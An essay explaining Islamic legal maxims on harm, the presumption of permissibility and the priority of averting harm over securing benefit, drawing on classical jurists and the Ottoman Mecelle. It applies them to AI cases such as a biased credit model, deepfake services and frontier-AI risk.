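# Islamic legal maxims on harm and blocking the means, applied to AI risk

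## How Islamic law rules on something new

Islamic legal maxims are short general rules that guide Muslim jurists when they judge new cases. Several of the best known concern harm. Together with the related doctrine of blocking the means, they help jurists decide when they may forbid something permitted because of what it might lead to.

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the question harder than usual. Writing and running software is lawful, but some researchers believe that the most capable systems could one day cause a catastrophe, and there are no past catastrophes of that kind from which to estimate the odds. A jurist has to decide how likely and how serious a harm must be before it justifies a restriction, using methods developed through disputes over wells, debts and divorces.

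### Sharia, fiqh and the schools

For Muslims, sharia is God's law as conveyed by the Qur'an and the example of the Prophet Muhammad. Fiqh is the body of detailed rules that jurists have derived from those two sources, on everything from prayer to partnership contracts. Legal theory (*usul al-fiqh*, "the roots of fiqh") is the method for deriving these rules. Kamali, in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, says it relates to fiqh as grammar does to a language. He adds that someone who has learned the rules without their evidence is not a jurist. A jurist knows, for example, that the evidence for the rule against taking other people's property is verse 2:188 of the Qur'an.

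Jurists commonly hold that the law as a whole serves to protect five things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. For instance, the ban on wine protects the intellect, and the ban on theft protects property. A jurist who thinks a new practice is harmful will usually try to show that it damages one of the five.

Most Muslims are Sunni, and Sunni jurists traditionally belong to one of four schools named after early scholars: the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools. The schools accept one another as legitimate, and many of their disagreements are about method. Hanafis, whose school was the official school of the Ottoman Empire, give weight to custom and to a jurist's sense of the fairer solution. Malikis and Hanbalis treat blocking the means as a source of rulings in its own right, while Hanafis and Shafi'is reach many of the same results by other methods. The Zahiris, another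 Sunni school with few followers today, follow the apparent (*zahir*) meaning of the texts and reject analogy.

The Twelver Shi'a, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, treat the teachings of twelve Imams from the Prophet's family as authoritative alongside his own. Their jurists reject analogy as Sunnis practise it. Most count human reason as a formal source of law, though a minority, the Akhbaris, rely on the transmitted reports.

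### Where a jurist looks for a ruling

Al-Shafi'i (d. 820), the founder of the Shafi'i school, set out the four sources of law that most Sunni jurists accept. A jurist facing a new case turns first to the Qur'an and then to hadith, the reports of what the Prophet said, did or approved. The third source is consensus, which requires the agreement of every qualified jurist of a generation and so is unlikely to settle much about a new technology. The last is analogy, in which the jurist identifies the reason behind a known ruling and asks whether it is present in the new case. Wine is unlawful because it intoxicates, so other intoxicants are unlawful too, but wine that has turned to vinegar is not.

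Where these four give no answer, jurists have other tools but disagree about most of them. Juristic preference means choosing the more equitable of several possible solutions; al-Shafi'i dismissed it as arbitrary law-making. Some jurists appeal to custom, some to unrestricted public interest (a benefit that no text specifically endorses or rejects), and some to blocking the means. Another tool is the presumption of continuity, under which whatever held before still holds until someone shows that it has changed.

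Jurists can use these tools to overturn an analogy as well as to fill a gap. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, reasoned by analogy that selling honeybees or silkworms was not allowed because the animals did not count as valuable property. His disciple al-Shaybani allowed such sales because they were common.

Kamali observes that the jurists who are strictest about other kinds of reasoning use the presumption of continuity most. Zahiris and Akhbaris apply it in nearly every case where the majority would use analogy, and Shafi'is apply it where Hanafis and Malikis would turn to custom or juristic preference. A jurist with fewer tools for extending a prohibition will therefore more often judge a new technology by the presumption, under which new things are usually permitted.

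No verse or hadith mentions coffee, for example. An opponent could compare it with wine, but the comparison fails unless coffee intoxicates, and a jurist who found that it did not had to rely on broader principles. Yılmaz (2025), in *Legal Maxims in Ottoman Law (Literature and Functions)*, finds that maxims became prominent in Ottoman fatwas on new things such as coffee and tobacco. He infers that maxims shaped the jurists' thinking more widely. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because Ottoman fatwas were short answers that seldom gave reasons.

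### Fatwas, judgments and statutes

A fatwa is an opinion on a question of Islamic law given by a qualified jurist, called a mufti. A private person, a judge or a government may ask for one, and it is not binding in itself. Someone who doubts it can ask another mufti. In principle a mufti should be capable of *ijtihad*, independent reasoning from the sources, but this requirement has changed over time. According to Shaham (2020), in *Legal Maxims (qawāʿid fiqhiyya) in Yūsuf al-Qaraḍāwī’s Jurisprudence and Fatwas*, Shafi'is of the thirteenth century relaxed it because too few people were left to give fatwas. Councils of jurists now also issue collective opinions. One is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (the Academy), the juristic body of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

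Fatwas change with circumstances. Early Hanafis forbade payment for teaching the Qur'an because they regarded teaching it as an act of worship. Later Hanafis allowed it once they saw that some people would not teach without pay.

A court judgment is harder to undo. The decision of a judge (*qadi*) binds the parties to the dispute, and a later judge cannot reverse it merely because of a different reading of the law. *Legal Maxims and Other Genres of Literature in Islamic Jurisprudence* (Kamali 2006) reports that jurists trace this rule to the caliph Umar, who departed from some of his predecessor's rulings without declaring them invalid.

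A statute reaches further than a fatwa or a court ruling because it binds even people who never consulted a jurist or went to court. The standard example is the Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, which a commission under the scholar and statesman Ahmed Cevdet Pasha compiled from Hanafi law. According to the online essay *history of majalla*, both the secular and the sharia courts of the empire applied it to Muslims and non-Muslims. A fatwa against a new technology restrains only those who choose to heed it, unless a court or a government adopts it.

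### What a maxim is

The Shafi'i jurist Taj al-Din al-Subki (d. 1370) gave the usual definition of a maxim (*qa'ida fiqhiyya*) as a general rule that covers all or most of the particular cases under it. The words "or most" allow for exceptions.

Jurists ruled on individual cases for about three centuries before anyone tried to condense the rulings into maxims. They treated a missing man as alive until someone proved his death. If a worshipper had washed for prayer and later wondered whether the washing still counted, they told him that it did. If a creditor proved a loan, they held that the debt stood until the debtor proved repayment. These rulings suggest a common rule, that doubt does not displace certainty. Al-Dabbas, an early Hanafi in Iraq, collected seventeen such rules, and al-Karkhi (d. 952) brought the number to thirty-nine. By Kamali's count, the total eventually passed 1,200,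 including narrower rules that govern a single topic.

Collections of legal maxims flourished in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, above all among Shafi'is. According to Shaham, legal theory in that school had become so entangled with theology and logic that lesser jurists were reluctant to give fatwas, and the collections offered them a simpler method for answering new questions.

Jurists single out five maxims as the most general. All five appear in the opening articles of the Mecelle:

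- Acts take their legal value from their purposes (Article 2).
- Certainty does not give way to doubt (Article 4).
- Hardship brings ease (Article 17).
- Harm must be removed (Article 20).
- Custom is a basis for judgment (Article 36).

The maxims on purposes, hardship and harm restate the Qur'an or hadith, and the one on harm rests on the no-harm hadith. Jurists extracted the maxim on certainty from decided cases. Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563), the most influential Hanafi author in the genre, counted six maxims rather than five. Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam (d. 1262) tried to reduce almost the whole law to one, that averting harm takes priority over securing benefit. Al-Subki complained that this ignored the specific character of the others.

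Twelver Shi'i jurists have their own collections of maxims, and Kamali, in *Qawa‘id al-Fiqh*, finds their arrangement close to that of the Sunni ones. Muhammad al-Husayn Kashif al-Ghita', a Shi'i commentator on the Mecelle, judged forty-five of its ninety-nine maxims important, found the rest overlapping or obscure, and added eighty-two more.

Jurists can agree on a maxim and still disagree about its results. Under the maxim on certainty, someone who eats before a day of fasting in Ramadan, unsure whether dawn has broken, has kept the fast, because night was certain and dawn was doubtful. Someone who eats in the evening, unsure whether the sun has set, has broken it, because daytime was certain. The starting point is clear in both cases. It is less clear when a husband has divorced his wife and cannot remember whether he pronounced the formula once, which would let him take her back, or three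 times, which would not. Most jurists treat the marriage as certain and count a single divorce. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, treated the divorce as certain and the right to take her back as doubtful, so he held that the marriage was over. Both sides applied the same maxim but disagreed about the starting point, and a dispute over a new technology can easily depend on the same choice.

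### Whether a maxim alone can ground a ruling

Some jurists ruled on novel questions directly from maxims, or held that this could be done. Al-Juwayni (d. 1085) argued that if no jurist capable of independent reasoning were left, people could rely on precise and easily known maxims to adapt the law to new situations. The Maliki jurist al-Qarafi (d. 1285) ranked the universal maxims alongside legal theory as sources of the law, and held that a judgment could be reversed if it violated an established maxim. In the seventeenth century, the Ottoman jurist Nazirzade compiled an alphabetical handbook of maxims to use as evidence for his fatwas. More recently, Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah have described maxims as a necessary basis for rulings on unprecedented cases.

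The Mecelle is more cautious. Article 1, as translated in *The Mejelle* (2017), explains that the courts will apply the detailed rules in the body of the code, and that the ninety-nine maxims are there to help readers understand and remember those rules. It acknowledges that a few maxims have exceptions when taken singly, but considers the set sound as a whole because the maxims qualify one another.

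Scholars also report an express warning to judges about relying on maxims, but they disagree on its terms. In Kamali's version, a judge may not rest a decision on a maxim unless the maxim derives from the Qur'an or hadith or has other evidence behind it. The no-harm maxim would meet that condition because it is itself a hadith. Yılmaz finds the warning in the report that the drafting commission submitted with the code. There the condition is a clear transmission from the books of the school, which in practice means an example from a Hanafi handbook or fatwa collection. This is much harder to meet for a machine that no Hanafi author ever saw, because a judge cannot act on any maxim until someone finds an old case that is similar enough to apply. The Ottoman Court of Appeal also ruled against deciding cases on maxims alone, though some courts kept citing them.

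The warning concerned judges, whose orders are enforceable, and a mufti has more freedom. Even so, most modern jurists are cautious. They regard maxims as only probably or predominantly valid, so they use them to guide reasoning about a new case, not to replace it. Kamali agrees that a maxim is persuasive, but he holds that a court order needs specific evidence bearing directly on the matter in dispute. His position seems the most workable for the harm maxims, because hardly any jurist denies that harm must be removed, but jurists can dispute whether a particular thing does harm, and they can't establish that from a maxim.

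### The presumption of permissibility

Most jurists accept the maxim that things and transactions are lawful until evidence shows otherwise, so anyone who claims that something new is forbidden has to supply the evidence. They base this presumption of permissibility on the Qur'an, which states that God created everything on earth for humankind (2:29) and made what is in the heavens and the earth serve them (45:13). They also cite a hadith that whatever God has left unmentioned is forgiven. Some of the Mu'tazila, an early school of rationalist theologians, held instead that everything is forbidden until there is some indication that it is allowed.

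The presumption of permissibility has limits. Sexual relations are presumed prohibited unless marriage makes them lawful. In worship, Hanbalis treat any act as void unless a text commands it, but they apply the presumption of permissibility to contracts more broadly than any other school. For example, they let a bride stipulate that her husband will take no second wife, since no text forbids such a clause. The other schools reject it as overriding something God has allowed.

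A new technology falls on the permissive side of these lines, so its maker does not need a verse that authorises it. Whoever wants it forbidden has to produce a text that covers it, a sound analogy with something already unlawful, or proof of a harm that the law recognises. The burden of proof in court is similar. Under Article 76 of the Mecelle, in the English text hosted by IIUM, a Malaysian university, the party who affirms a claim must bring evidence, and the party who denies it need only swear an oath.

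Still, the presumption is a weak kind of proof. It is a branch of the presumption of continuity, which Kamali calls the last ground of fatwa: a jurist turns to it only after the Qur'an, hadith, consensus and analogy have yielded nothing, and any other proof that conflicts with it prevails. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the objector but does not settle how much proof is needed. In property cases a mere possibility is not enough, since an owner does not lose a house because he might have sold it. It is less obvious what would be enough for a forecast about a machine, which has no witnesses or documents as a past sale does.

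Kamali's examples suggest that the presumption covers a new thing even before anyone has shown it to be harmless. When nobody can establish the status of an unfamiliar food or drink, he treats it as lawful, without requiring proof that it is beneficial. There is some room for argument, because at one point he describes the presumption as the norm for matters that are beneficial and free of evil consequences. A strict reader could take that as a condition, so that the maker of a new device would have to show it harmless before the presumption applied. On the reading his examples support, a new thing is lawful when its status is in doubt, so a jurist who wants to restrict an AI system before it has hurt anybody must first find evidence strong enough to displace the presumption.

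## The no-harm hadith and the rules for choosing between harms

The main authority on harm in Islamic law is the Prophet's saying *la darar wa la dirar*, "no harm and no reciprocating harm". Some versions add "in Islam". The saying includes no examples or penalties, so jurists have drawn on other evidence to decide what counts as harm and how to deal with it.

### How reliable the hadith is

Muslim scholars grade a hadith partly by its chain of transmission, the series of people who passed it on. The no-harm hadith's chain has a gap in the *Muwatta*, Malik's book of law and hadith. Malik's informant got it from his father, who attributed it to the Prophet without naming the companion who had heard it. Two later collectors, Ibn Maja and al-Daraqutni, also recorded it. *Rulings on Harm and Its Rules in Islamic Fiqh* (Djafer, 2025) quotes the Shafi'i scholar al-Nawawi (d. 1277), who considered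 their chain complete. He graded the hadith "good", one step below the soundest grade, because its various chains strengthen one another. The Hanbali scholar Ibn Rajab reviewed the chains and agreed. Ibn Hazm, a leading Zahiri, classed it as a report with a missing link.

Few jurists have judged the report by its chain of transmission alone. *An Overview Of Economic Policy of "Injury (Damage) May Not Be Met* (Esen, 2017) sums up the usual position, which is that the report is weak in transmission but beyond doubt in content. The Qur'an forbids parents to harm each other through their child (2:233), and the Prophet stopped a man from harming his neighbour. Samura ibn Jundub owned a palm tree in another man's orchard, and his visits to it disturbed the family who lived there. The Prophet asked him to sell the tree, then to move it, then to give it away for a reward in the next life. Samura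 refused each time, so the Prophet told him that he was doing harm and told the orchard's owner to uproot the tree.

The caliph Umar later overruled a landowner who was obstructing his neighbour's irrigation even though the water would also have benefited the landowner's own fields. A jurist who rejected the hadith's chain of transmission would still have these precedents to support the rule.

### The two words

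Jurists disagree about why the hadith uses two words for harm. Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah list six readings in *Framework for Harm Elimination in Light of the Islamic Legal Maxims*. In the simplest, the words are synonyms and the second adds emphasis. Many scholars prefer to give the second word its own meaning, and one common suggestion is that *darar* means starting a harm and *dirar* means answering harm with harm. On that reading, the hadith forbids revenge. Someone whose neighbour has smashed his cart may claim compensation but may not smash the neighbour's cart.

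Ibn Abd al-Barr (d. 1071), a Maliki, took *darar* to mean harming others for one's own benefit, and *dirar* to mean harming them for no benefit, such as stopping people from using something when their use would do one no harm. Umar's landowner fits the description of *dirar* well. Other jurists held that *dirar* is deliberate and *darar* is not. Two other readings make little practical difference. One is that one word is a noun and the other a verb, and the other is that one word covers a single harm and the other several.

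Most of these readings forbid much the same acts. Ibn Abd al-Barr's reading, like the others, forbids both a company from selling a harmful product for profit and a prankster from doing harm that gains him nothing. The reading about retaliation matters most for computer security, because it gives a firm hit by a cyberattack a clear reason not to attack the hackers' machines in return.

### Which harms count

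The jurists whom Muhsin and colleagues survey set four conditions that a harm must meet before the law will act on it. The harm must be real and excessive (*fahish*). It must also result from infringement, arbitrary conduct or negligence, and it must damage a legitimate interest of the person complaining. A "real" harm need not have happened already, because the same jurists have a class of rules for preventing harm in advance.

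Loss alone does not meet these conditions. In an example from Ali Haydar, an Ottoman commentator on the Mecelle, a trader who fears for his profits may not keep a rival out of the market. The trader would lose money, but he has no right to his customers. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is in a similar position, unless the generator's maker has infringed one of her rights, for instance by copying her protected work.

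Ordinary hardship does not count as harm either. Morocco's Court of Cassation held that neighbours cannot demand an end to the normal and unavoidable annoyances of living side by side, such as smoke, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

The law itself also imposes some harms, such as prison sentences and fines. Jurists see no conflict with the hadith, because these penalties do justice and protect other people. The Hanbali jurist al-Tufi (d. 1316) paraphrased the hadith as a ban on all harm except where religion specifically requires it.

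Besides scripture, Djafer accepts evidence of harm from reason, experience and custom, as confirmed by specialists, and gives the examples of doctors on tobacco and environmental scientists on exhaust fumes. On that approach, an engineer's audit can supply evidence of whether an AI system is harmful.

### How far an owner may go

The founders of the schools disagreed about whether the hadith restricts what people do with their own property. According to Esen, Abu Hanifa put ownership first and left an owner's duty to his neighbours largely to conscience, except in extreme cases. Al-Shafi'i thought the hadith was too general to restrict an owner, though he too made an exception for extreme harm. Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal treated the hadith as the main rule limiting an owner's rights.

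Later Hanafis moved towards Malik's view. They thought that religious feeling no longer restrained people as it once had, so the courts had to step in. The Mecelle adopted their position, and its Article 1200 requires the removal of excessive harm in every case. A firm that defended a harmful model by arguing that it ran on the firm's own servers would have had some support from Abu Hanifa, but very little from his later followers.

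### The rules for removing and comparing harms

The Mecelle covers harm in short articles. Esen quotes Article 19 in English as "Injury may not be met by injury", which conveys only the second half of the hadith, but the Arabic has both halves. Most of the cases below come from the code or from the Ottoman commentaries that Esen summarises.

| Mecelle article | Rule | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | No harm and no reciprocating harm | Someone who has received counterfeit money may not pass it on. |
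| 20 | Harm is removed | A beekeeper must give up his bees if they damage a nearby vineyard. |
| 21–23 | Necessity permits forbidden things, but only as far and as long as it lasts | A starving person may eat someone else's bread, but must pay for it later (Article 33). |
| 25 | Harm is not removed by its like | A starving person may not take food from someone equally hungry. |
| 26 | Private harm is borne to avert public harm | An incompetent doctor may not practise. |
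| 27 | The greater harm is removed by the lesser | A man builds on land he has bought, and then the true owner appears. If the building is worth more than the land, the builder may keep both by paying for the land. |
| 28, 29 | Of two evils, the lesser is chosen | An ox gets its head stuck in a jar. The owner of the more valuable of the two pays for the other and keeps both. |
| 31 | Harm is repelled as far as possible | Someone who has seized another person's property must return it, or replace it if it no longer exists. |
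| 7 | Long standing does not legitimise harm | An old sewer may not go on draining into a river from which the public takes water. |

The articles in the table mostly concern conflicts between harms, but Article 30 gives averting harm priority over securing benefit.

Under Articles 20, 25 and 27 together, a remedy is acceptable only if any new harm it causes is smaller than the harm it removes. Surgery is acceptable because the disease is worse than the operation, but killing a patient to end his pain is not. The comparison is easiest when different interests are at stake. Passengers may throw cargo off a sinking ship, for example, because life ranks above property.

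If the harms are equal, people may choose between them, but jurists have disagreed about particular cases. In one, an attacker makes a man choose between being killed and jumping off a cliff. Abu Hanifa said the man could choose either. His disciples Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani said the man must not jump, because that would be like suicide.

Article 26 gives extra weight to the public interest. Ottoman commentators used it to justify controlling food prices and keeping a cookshop out of the clothes market. A person who suffers for the public good may still be owed compensation. Al-Shatibi (d. 1388) held that someone who loses land to a new mosque must receive other land or money in return, and Muhsin and colleagues apply this to any permanent loss. The larger group does not always take priority. A farmer whose field is higher up has the first right to irrigation water and does not need the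 consent of the farmers below.

Many jurists read Article 31 as a duty to prevent harm in advance by every available means. The Syrian jurist Ahmad al-Zarqa read it as a limit on Article 20, concerned more with repair than with prevention. On his reading, harm must be removed, but if complete removal is impossible, reducing it or paying compensation is enough.

Article 6 of the code, as reproduced in *maxims of islamic jurisprudence*, leaves things as they have been from time immemorial, but Article 7 prevents anyone from using that rule to defend a harm. *Impact of Jurisprudential Heritage in the Organisation of the Medina of Tunis* (Ben Ammar, 2024) describes an eighteenth-century Hanafi treatise on disputed walls whose author still treated long use as proof of a right unless someone showed otherwise. Al-Zarqa held that a harm could continue only if the person causing it had a right to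 do so to begin with, however old the harm was. The Moroccan court also seems to have protected a harm that was there first, though the summary is in rough English.

### Neighbours in the Maghrib

Jurists in the Maghrib, the western part of North Africa, and in Muslim Spain left the fullest record of how the hadith was applied. *A Legal Aesthetic of Medieval and Pre-Modern Arab-Muslim Urban Architectural Space* (O'Meara, 2009) describes a body of building law that ran from about the tenth century to the nineteenth and consisted mainly of legal opinions and court records. Two of its best-known writers were the Malikis Ibn al-Imam, in tenth-century Spain, and Ibn al-Rami, a builder in fourteenth-century Tunis.

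Jurists had few specific texts on building. They derived no building rules from the Qur'an, and they did not apply the hadiths on building rigidly. One hadith recommends that a disputed street be seven cubits wide, but many streets were wider or narrower. Jurists frequently cited the no-harm hadith, although it does not mention buildings.

Smoke was one of the clearer cases. Citing Malik and his disciples, Ibn al-Rami reported that smoke from public ovens and bathhouses was forbidden. He also cited a Qur'anic verse about a day when the sky will bring forth smoke (44:10), but the ruling did not depend on it.

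An earlier exchange shows that neighbours could object before any harm occurred. Sahnun, a ninth-century judge in Kairouan, asked Malik's disciple Ibn al-Qasim about a man who wanted to build an oven, a bathhouse or a mill on his empty plot. Ibn al-Qasim replied that the neighbours could stop the project if it would harm them with smoke or something comparable, because Malik had taught that people may not harm their neighbours. Their objection rested entirely on what the building would do, though everyone already knew the effects of an oven.

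Windows raised a different problem because they cause no physical damage. An Arabic study of harm between neighbours, *مضار الجوار في البنيان و تطبيقاته في الفقه الإسلامي*, lists windows and balconies that expose the private parts of a neighbour's house alongside smoke, bad smells, threshing floors and buildings that block sun and air. Such windows harm the people in the house by exposing them to view. According to Ben Ammar, residents of Tunisian towns still recognise a custom against looking into a neighbour's house. The same reasoning extends easily to an AI system that identifies strangers from photographs, which also does no physical harm to people or property.

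The general rule covered noise. Modern writers on this law give the example of an owner who turns a building into a factory and disturbs the neighbors. This is *darar* in Ibn Abd al-Barr's sense, since the owner profits from it. The Arabic study includes shops on its list because they disturb residents, and Ibn al-Qasim's reference to comparable nuisances was broad enough to cover more than smoke.

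The hadith alone could not settle how much noise or smoke was too much. In a 1998 study that Esen quotes, Kahera and Benmira found that Maghribi muftis gave considerable weight to local custom and needed much discretion, especially where individual and public rights conflicted. Their rulings are harder to apply to AI because a mufti in Tunis could ask what people in the quarter normally put up with, while there is hardly any settled custom yet about what people must put up with from a machine.

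### A harmful AI system already in use

The most direct recent application of the hadith to AI is *The Rule of Harm and Its Applications to AI Crimes*, by the Saudi fiqh scholar Loloah Al-Anazi (2026). She places liability on people and never on the machine, and argues that victims must not lose their claims because algorithms were involved. In her view, whoever owns or controls an AI system must pay for the damage it does if they broke the rules or were negligent, for example by ignoring its warnings or failing to intervene when a human was needed. She relies on the maxim that whoever takes the gain also bears the loss, which has a close equivalent in Article 87 of the Mecelle.

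The paper should be read with some caution, because two passages still contain what appear to be a chatbot's replies offering the author a polished version of her text. Its position on liability is conventional, however, and follows from older rules about property.

A biased credit model shows how these rules work together. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who receives financing. An audit compares applicants with the same repayment record and finds that the model refuses 30% of those from one district and 15% of everyone else.

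The applicants from the district must first show that they have suffered more than a loss. The bank can say that nobody has a right to its money, just as the trader had no right to his customers. The applicants' best answer is that a bank which invites the public to apply owes each applicant a decision based on their own record. A jurist could dispute that duty, and the rest of the case depends on it. If the jurist accepts it, a doubled refusal rate is probably excessive, and the bank becomes negligent, at the latest, when it reads the audit and carries on as before.

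The next step is to compare remedies. The bank could equalise the figures by refusing 30% of applicants everywhere, but this would injure people who had done nothing wrong and help nobody in the district, so Article 25 rules it out. Stopping all financing would probably do more harm than the model does. The bank could instead have staff review every refusal from the district while engineers correct the model. It would lose money and time, a lesser harm than the one the review removes, so Article 27 supports this remedy. Article 31 still requires the review even if it catches only some of the unfair refusals. Under Article 7, the bank cannot plead that its human staff had turned the district away for decades. Once the model is fixed, the bank may use it freely again, since Article 24 makes a thing lawful again when the obstacle to it has gone.

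The bank should pay for all this because it profits from the model, though it may have a claim against a negligent developer. Compensating individual applicants is harder because, on these figures, about half of the people refused in the district would have been refused anyway, and the audit cannot show which half. Reopening all the refused applications would repair more of the harm than paying everyone, and it would not reward people whom a fair model would also have refused.

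A deepfake service that makes sexual images of real people without their consent is an easier case. The victims lose privacy and reputation, which the law protects. The operator loses only the income from a wrongful business, which is not a legitimate interest, so closing the service does not replace one harm with another. The operator bears the cost of closure. A victim may claim compensation but may not retaliate with a fake image of the operator. If most customers use the tool to make harmless films, closure would harm them too, so a jurist should first ask whether blocking the abusive uses would be enough.

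### From harm to risk

Some of Al-Anazi's examples concern damage that may never happen. She treats cybersecurity as a religious duty that applies before any attack, so an organisation that neglects updates is already at fault. She also imagines a faulty disease-tracking program that causes a whole city to be quarantined, and objects that this would replace a limited harm with a larger one.

She is stricter about self-driving cars. She rules out their unrestricted use until the software can match human judgement and reactions in an emergency, because harm is not removed by its like. But applying that maxim requires a comparison, and she does not say how many people human drivers kill. If the cars caused fewer deaths overall, Article 27 would favour them even if they handled some emergencies worse than a person.

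*From Remedial to Preventive Justice* (Semida, Al-Rawe and colleagues, 2026) claims more broadly that liability in Islamic law extends to exposing others to risk, even when no damage follows. Its main evidence is a rule that a court may stop an owner from working on his own property if the work is certain or likely to do his neighbour serious harm, for instance by bringing down a wall or causing a leak. The paper also cites Ibn Rajab as accepting risk as a basis for liability, but does not quote him.

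This is good evidence that a judge may order someone to stop, but weak evidence that anyone owes money for a risk that caused no harm. In the Mecelle's examples, compensation follows an actual loss, and some losses are not compensated. If an animal falls into a well that a man has dug on his own land, he owes nothing (Article 91). If he digs the well in a public road and someone else drives the animal into it, the person who drove it in pays (Article 90).

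The foreign law that Semida and colleagues admire also mostly concerns orders. China's Civil Code, for example, lets a person in danger demand that the danger be eliminated. Their draft statute does not depend on the wider claim about liability, since it would let a judge order precautions against an imminent or unlawful threat, with a fine for disobedience.

The power to prevent harm has strong support in the older sources. Ibn al-Qasim allowed neighbours to stop an oven before anyone lit it. The Mecelle bars an incompetent doctor from practising even if no patient has died. Djafer cites a hadith in which the Prophet told people carrying arrows through a mosque or market to hold them by the heads so that they would not injure anyone. These people mean no harm and will probably do none, but the precaution takes almost no effort.

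These precedents all concern dangers that people knew from experience. A jurist can apply them to an AI system that gives medical advice, because testers can count its mistakes before release and compare them with a doctor's. They help less with the catastrophe that some researchers fear from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A jurist who wanted to stop the training of such a system could not argue that everyone knows its effects, as Ibn al-Qasim could about an oven.

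## Averting harm before securing benefit, and what this means for frontier AI

Someone who wants to stop frontier AI before it has hurt anybody might cite Article 30 of the Mecelle, which *maxims of islamic jurisprudence* translates as "Repelling an evil is preferable to securing a benefit." This maxim compares a harm with a benefit, whereas the rules on choosing the lesser evil compare one harm with another. In its plainest sense, it lets a jurist reject a technology without working out how much good it would do, though few jurists have gone that far.

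### The evidence for the priority

The usual proof text is a verse (2:219) which says that wine and gambling bring people some benefit, but that the sin in them is greater. Muhsin and colleagues explain that wine brought profits to traders but clouded the mind, ruined health and caused discord in families. Ibn Abd al-Salam took the verse to mean that God forbade wine and gambling, despite their benefits, because their harm is greater.

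The verse does not show that harm takes priority whatever its size, since there would then have been no need to compare it with the benefit. The verse also gives the result of God's comparison, and no text does the same for a new technology. Most commentators date the outright ban on wine to a later verse (5:90) and report that some Muslims kept drinking in the meantime.

The other main proof is a hadith of the highest grade, in which the Prophet told his followers to avoid whatever he forbade and to do as much as they could of whatever he commanded. Because only the commands are limited to what people are able to do, many jurists infer that avoiding wrong matters more than doing good.

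The Moroccan scholar Ahmad al-Raysuni rejects this inference in an Arabic essay on securing benefits and averting harms. He argues that anyone can refrain from an act, because refraining takes no effort or equipment, while acting takes both and people sometimes lack them. On his account, the hadith allows for what people can manage and does not rank one duty above the other. This seems right, though necessity can suspend prohibitions too (6:119). The hadith has a further weakness when applied to a new technology, because it concerns things the Prophet had already forbidden, and whether frontier AI is forbidden is the point in dispute.

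Muhsin and colleagues also argue that people should not be lenient with small evils, because these can spread like fires and epidemics until they engulf everyone. As a reason for caution about technology, this applies to a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, but not to a biased credit model, which stays where the bank installed it.

Some scholars reversed this priority. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) gave twenty-two arguments that doing what God commands matters more than avoiding what he forbids. The Qur'an commentator Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) reasoned that if abstaining were the main purpose of religion, God should not have created anyone, because before creation nobody was doing wrong.

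Al-Raysuni draws on both men to criticise Islamic movements that, in his view, spend too much energy fighting vice. He compares benefits to food, and avoiding harm to diet and medicine. A sick person may need the medicine first, and he accepts that people must sometimes deal with a dangerous harm first, even if they lose some benefits. His essay weakens the claim that the sources always put avoiding harm first. But it concerns how believers should spend their efforts, so it does not show that building a new machine is more important than preventing an injury.

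### The absolute and the conditional reading

On the absolute reading of the maxim, people should give up any benefit that comes with a real harm. Al-Raysuni describes this as the popular understanding, which preachers often repeat. The rule is simple to apply, and it protects people who are too optimistic about what they stand to gain.

It would also forbid almost everything. Ibn Abd al-Salam observed that pure benefits and pure harms are both rare, and that most things contain some of each. Al-Shatibi gave the example of marriage, where a man with a family to feed may earn money in dubious ways when honest work is scarce. If that were a reason to forbid marriage, nobody could marry. He said the same of studying and of attending funerals, where people may see or hear things they should not. He asked only that they take reasonable care.

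Even writers who give priority to averting harm qualify the rule. An Arabic article on the website IslamOnline quotes a modern handbook by Muhammad Sidqi, who says that averting harm usually comes first, unless the benefit outweighs the harm. In one of his examples, a woman who has to perform a full ritual washing but has nothing to screen her from men should postpone the washing. In another, merchants may not sell wine or narcotics, however profitable the trade. In both cases the harm is something the law already forbids, so the examples are little help with a device whose legal status is undecided.

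On the conditional reading, the outcome depends on whether the harm or the benefit is greater. Ibn Abd al-Salam, whom the same article quotes, made this comparison only when people could not both secure the benefit and avert the harm. If the harm is greater, they should avert it and disregard the lost benefit. If the benefit is greater, they should take it and accept the harm. If the two are equal, they may choose between them or suspend judgement. According to Muhsin and colleagues, he identified sixty-three cases in which the benefit prevails. In one, a person under threat may speak words of disbelief to save their life, as long as they keep their faith inwardly.

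Ibn Taymiyya reached much the same rule, despite his view about commands and prohibitions. In *Weighing Between Evils and Goods* (translated by al-Haj, 2025), he says that when a good and an evil are inseparable, the stronger takes precedence.

Jurists agree less about cases where harm and benefit are equal. Muhsin and colleagues write that averting harm takes priority only in such cases, but their table gives Ibn Abd al-Salam's answer for them, choice or suspension. The Shafi'i jurist al-Zarkashi (d. 1392) recorded an older dispute over whether an equal harm cancels a benefit proposed as the reason for a ruling. The majority said it does, citing the priority of averting harm and adding that people do not ordinarily call something a benefit when it brings equal harm. Al-Razi and al-Baydawi replied that the benefit is still there. Al-Zarkashi concluded that neither side could act on such a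 benefit, so they differed only in their reasons.

How a jurist treats ties between harm and benefit could decide whether a new technology is permitted. A jurist who gives priority to averting harm in such cases will forbid the technology. If the jurist instead suspends judgement, there is no ruling, and the presumption of permissibility would then probably leave the technology lawful.

The conditional reading also bears on al-Subki's objection to Ibn Abd al-Salam's single principle. Kamali gives that principle as averting harm first, which would be an odd choice for Ibn Abd al-Salam, who listed sixty-three cases in which benefit takes precedence. In the Arabic passage that later jurists quote, al-Subki describes the principle more broadly, as attending to benefits and averting harms. He even remarks that one could reduce everything to benefits alone, since averting harm is itself a benefit.

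He complained that such reductions are forced, and that anyone who wants clarity will need more than fifty maxims, or even hundreds. He had a point, because a jurist who tells an AI developer to do more good than harm has not said whose consent the developer needs or who pays when the system fails.

### The readings as decision rules

Suppose an activity has benefit *B* and harm *H*, measured in the same unit, and nobody can get the benefit without the harm.

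- Absolute reading: forbid the activity if *H* is greater than zero.
- Conditional reading, as Ibn Abd al-Salam gave it: forbid the activity if *H* is greater than *B*, and permit it if *B* is greater than *H*. If they are equal, choose or suspend judgement.
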